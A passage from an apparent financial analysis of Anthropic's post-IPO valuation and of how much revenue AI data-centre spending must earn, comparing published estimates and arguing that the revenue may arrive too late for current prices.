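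The $144 billion is also hard to reconcile with a profit of $89 billion in 2035. At 25 times earnings, Anthropic would then be worth $2.2 trillion, or about $940 billion today at a discount rate of 10%. Even at 15 times earnings, it would be worth about $570 billion today. New Constructs must therefore expect Anthropic to use a lot of cash before 2035, or place little value on the years after that.

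New Constructs' case against the business is stronger than its valuation. AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. New Constructs cites an index of token prices that fell from $2.04 in late May 2026 to $0.96 in early October, and concludes that a company without control over its prices will never earn much. But Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, while the index was falling. Its customers evidently bought far more tokens or kept paying above the going rate. Falling prices make a 25% margin doubtful, but they don't rule out profit.

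Anthropic's supporters expect much of the growth to come early. Investors were counting on revenue of $190-200 billion in 2028, according to Euronext's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast*. If Anthropic sells $195 billion that year, it needs to grow by only 16% a year over the following eight years to reach $620 billion. That is about 13% a year after inflation. Under 4% of companies that started with more than $50 billion of sales grew by more than 10% a year for a decade.

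Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush recommended Anthropic's shares in November, with price targets of up to $150 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). At $150 the company would be worth $2.7 trillion. All three brokers also earn investment banking fees from companies that sell shares, so they have a commercial reason to be optimistic, just as sellers of sceptical research have a reason to be alarming.

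Cape Fear Advisors found that the return from buying Anthropic at $2 trillion depends heavily on sales over the next twelve months. The firm assumed that Anthropic would later match Alphabet's best decade. If the third quarter's slowdown continues, sales would be about $82 billion next year and buyers would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than government bonds pay. Even a decade like Amazon's best would raise that return only to 6.4% to 8.8%. If sales instead grow at the slowest rate the firm could measure in Anthropic's record, they would reach $193 billion and buyers would earn 11.4% to 13.9% a year. Analysts' average sales forecast for 2027 is about $130 billion, roughly midway between the two scenarios.

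### What a year of data-centre spending has to earn

The large cloud companies can lean on their older businesses, but their new data centres still have to pay for themselves. Suppose the $730 billion that the four expect to spend in 2026 has to earn 10% a year, with the same split between servers and buildings as in the earlier depreciation estimate:

1. Servers and network equipment cost $475 billion. To recover that over six years with a 10% return, their owners need $109 billion a year.
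2. Buildings and power connections cost $255 billion. Over twenty years, they need $30 billion a year.
3. The total of $139 billion consists of $92 billion of depreciation and $47 billion of return. If electricity, repairs, staff and taxes take 30% of revenue, the remaining 70% has to cover the $139 billion, so revenue has to be about $200 billion a year.

If servers last only four years, the figure rises to about $260 billion. The 30% for running costs is a guess, and some of the spending is on warehouses. Still, each $100 spent on data centres probably has to bring in $27 to $35 of extra revenue a year until the servers wear out.

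Each further year of AI spending raises the revenue required. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model in which that spending rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. On that path, the equipment bought from 2025 to 2030 would require about $1.5 trillion of revenue a year by 2030. AI's final customers would have to spend more than that, because the companies that sell AI also have costs other than computing. If computing takes 58 cents of each dollar of sales, as it did at Anthropic in the third quarter, customers would have to spend about $2.7 trillion a year.

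Well-known estimates of the revenue that AI needs range from $600 billion to $3 trillion a year, largely because they measure different things. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, published the $600 billion estimate in June 2024. He doubled Nvidia's expected yearly sales of $150 billion, because chips are only about half the cost of running a data centre. He then doubled the result to leave the companies that use the chips a gross margin of 50%.

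The consulting firm Bain calculated in September 2025 that the AI industry would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030. It expected the industry to spend $500 billion a year on data centres and assumed that cloud companies can sustain spending of about a quarter of their revenue. Even if businesses reinvested everything AI saved them, Bain thought the industry would be $800 billion short. JPMorgan's analysts estimated in November 2025 that a 10% return on the AI investment they expected through 2030 would require $650 billion in revenue a year, indefinitely, or about $35 a month from every iPhone user.

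The newest figures are in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026), which reports that several independent estimates of extra annual revenue by 2030 now fall between $2.4 trillion and $3.0 trillion. Bernstein and Cummings, economists who have repeatedly argued that AI is a bubble, give their own estimate of $13 trillion to $18 trillion over ten years for the big cloud companies.

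| Estimate | Date | Revenue needed | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn, Sequoia | June 2024 | $600 billion a year | Invests in AI companies |
| Bain | September 2025 | $2 trillion a year by 2030 | Sells advice on AI |
| JPMorgan | November 2025 | $650 billion a year, indefinitely | Arranges finance for data centres |
| Estimates compared by Bernstein and Cummings | October 2026 | $2.4–3.0 trillion a year by 2030 | Varies |

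Spending now exceeds what the older estimates assumed. Nvidia sold $75.2 billion of data-centre products in one quarter early in 2026, or about $300 billion a year at that pace, so Cahn's method would now put the required revenue at $1.2 trillion. Applying Bain's ratio to the $730 billion that four companies alone will spend in 2026 gives $2.9 trillion. JPMorgan's figure is the hardest to update because it depends on when the investment happens and how long the equipment lasts.

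Bernstein and Cummings say that $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion is five to six times what the companies now make from AI, even on a very broad definition of AI revenue. To get there by 2030, revenue would have to grow by 50% to 57% a year. At least one company, Amazon, forecasts growth nearly that fast. Fitzgerald quotes its forecast that AWS will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion of revenue in five to ten years. Reaching $1 trillion by 2031 would require growth of about 41% a year from 2025, while reaching it by 2036 would require 20%. Servers last six years, so revenue that arrives only in 2036 would come too late to pay for those installed now.

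### The argument that AI is priced too early

These figures support an argument that doesn't depend on AI failing:

1. New markets take a decade or more to become large.
2. AI share prices and data centres need the revenue sooner than that, or need more of it than markets have ever supplied so quickly.
3. Many companies will run out of money before enough revenue arrives.
4. Shareholders in those companies will therefore lose heavily even if AI eventually earns everything its supporters expect.

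**Markets take a decade or more to become large.** American online advertising took fourteen years to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion, and AWS took eight. The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws* cites the research group Epoch AI, which found that only seven American companies in fifty years had made that jump within ten.

The best reply is that AI companies have already broken the pattern. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, Epoch AI's You and Bye (2026) calculate that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The time companies take to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion of revenue may also have been falling for decades. FutureSearch counts 28 years for Microsoft, 18 for Amazon, 14 for Google and 6 for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.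 This list includes only successful companies, so it proves little about the average one, but it does show that size limits growth less than it used to.

Whether OpenAI and Anthropic can justify valuations of $1.25 trillion and $1.5 trillion depends on how much their growth slows from here. Their combined sales have to double about every three years to reach the required $1.14 trillion in ten years. They would reach $1.7 trillion if they grew as fast as AWS, whose sales doubled every two and a half years after passing $10 billion. Online advertising doubled every four years after it passed $10 billion, and at that rate the two companies would reach only about $610 billion.

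One reason to expect the faster rate is that AI keeps getting more capable. Each new model can do work that earlier ones could not, which expands the market, whereas fibre-optic cables only carried data. Cape Fear Advisors notes that models less than six months old earned more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's prospectus puts the world's wages for knowledge work at more than $40 trillion in 2025, and $620 billion is under 2% of that.

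The same evidence shows why better models may not enrich shareholders. If most revenue comes from models released in the past six months, a developer that falls behind for half a year can lose most of its sales, and staying ahead costs tens of billions of dollars a year. When several developers improve together, competition lowers prices, and much of the benefit goes to customers. Customers buy AI largely because it costs less than the work it replaces, so total wages are a poor measure of the market.

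**Revenue would have to arrive too soon to justify current prices.** This is clearest for data centres, because their servers wear out. For shares, it depends on the company. To justify its $4.9 trillion valuation in the first half of 2026, Nvidia needed its annual profit to reach about $510 billion in ten years. New Constructs puts its after-tax operating profit over the past year at $184 billion, so it needed growth of only 11% a year, but that starting profit depends on the boom in building data centres.

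Supporters of Anthropic's valuation can answer that a share price is an average over many possible futures. Suppose the company has a one-in-five chance of $2.3 trillion of sales in 2036 and will otherwise reach $200 billion. The average is $620 billion, which is what the listing price requires at the assumed margin. The price is then fair, even though a buyer has a four-in-five chance of losing about two-thirds of the investment in today's money. Base rates can't rule this out, because hardly anyone has observed a company with such prospects before.

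The odds have to make sense for the whole industry, however. If OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI each deserve the same one-in-five chance, investors are counting on one of the five companies to succeed on this scale. That seems possible with $40 trillion of wages at stake, but the winner would have to keep a 25% margin on sales more than three times Amazon's, even as rivals offer similar models for less, and without governments intervening. A one-in-twenty chance would be just as easy to defend, and it would cut the average to about $305 billion and halve the fair price.

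**The money will run out first.** The main example is OpenAI, which projects that it will use $278 billion more cash than it brings in from 2026 through 2030, according to Sacra. That averages about $56 billion a year, and OpenAI is already struggling to raise $20 billion. Smaller builders such as CoreWeave have even less time.

Anthropic is in a much better position. Before its listing it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz, and the listing then brought in more. In the first nine months of 2026 its operating loss was about 4 cents per dollar of revenue. Bernstein and Cummings stress that it lost $1.76 per dollar in 2025, more than five times Amazon's rate in 1999, but that comparison is out of date. A company with this much cash could survive several poor years, as Amazon did after borrowing just before the Nasdaq's peak.

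Anthropic's weak point is its computing commitments, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion, or about ten years of revenue at October's pace. It would take in that much in a little over five years if sales keep growing by 25% a year, and in nearly eight if they grow by 8% a year, as Cisco's did. Whether that is fast enough depends on when the payments fall due and how much of each dollar is left after other costs. If the revenue comes late, it also depends on whether suppliers and lenders will wait.
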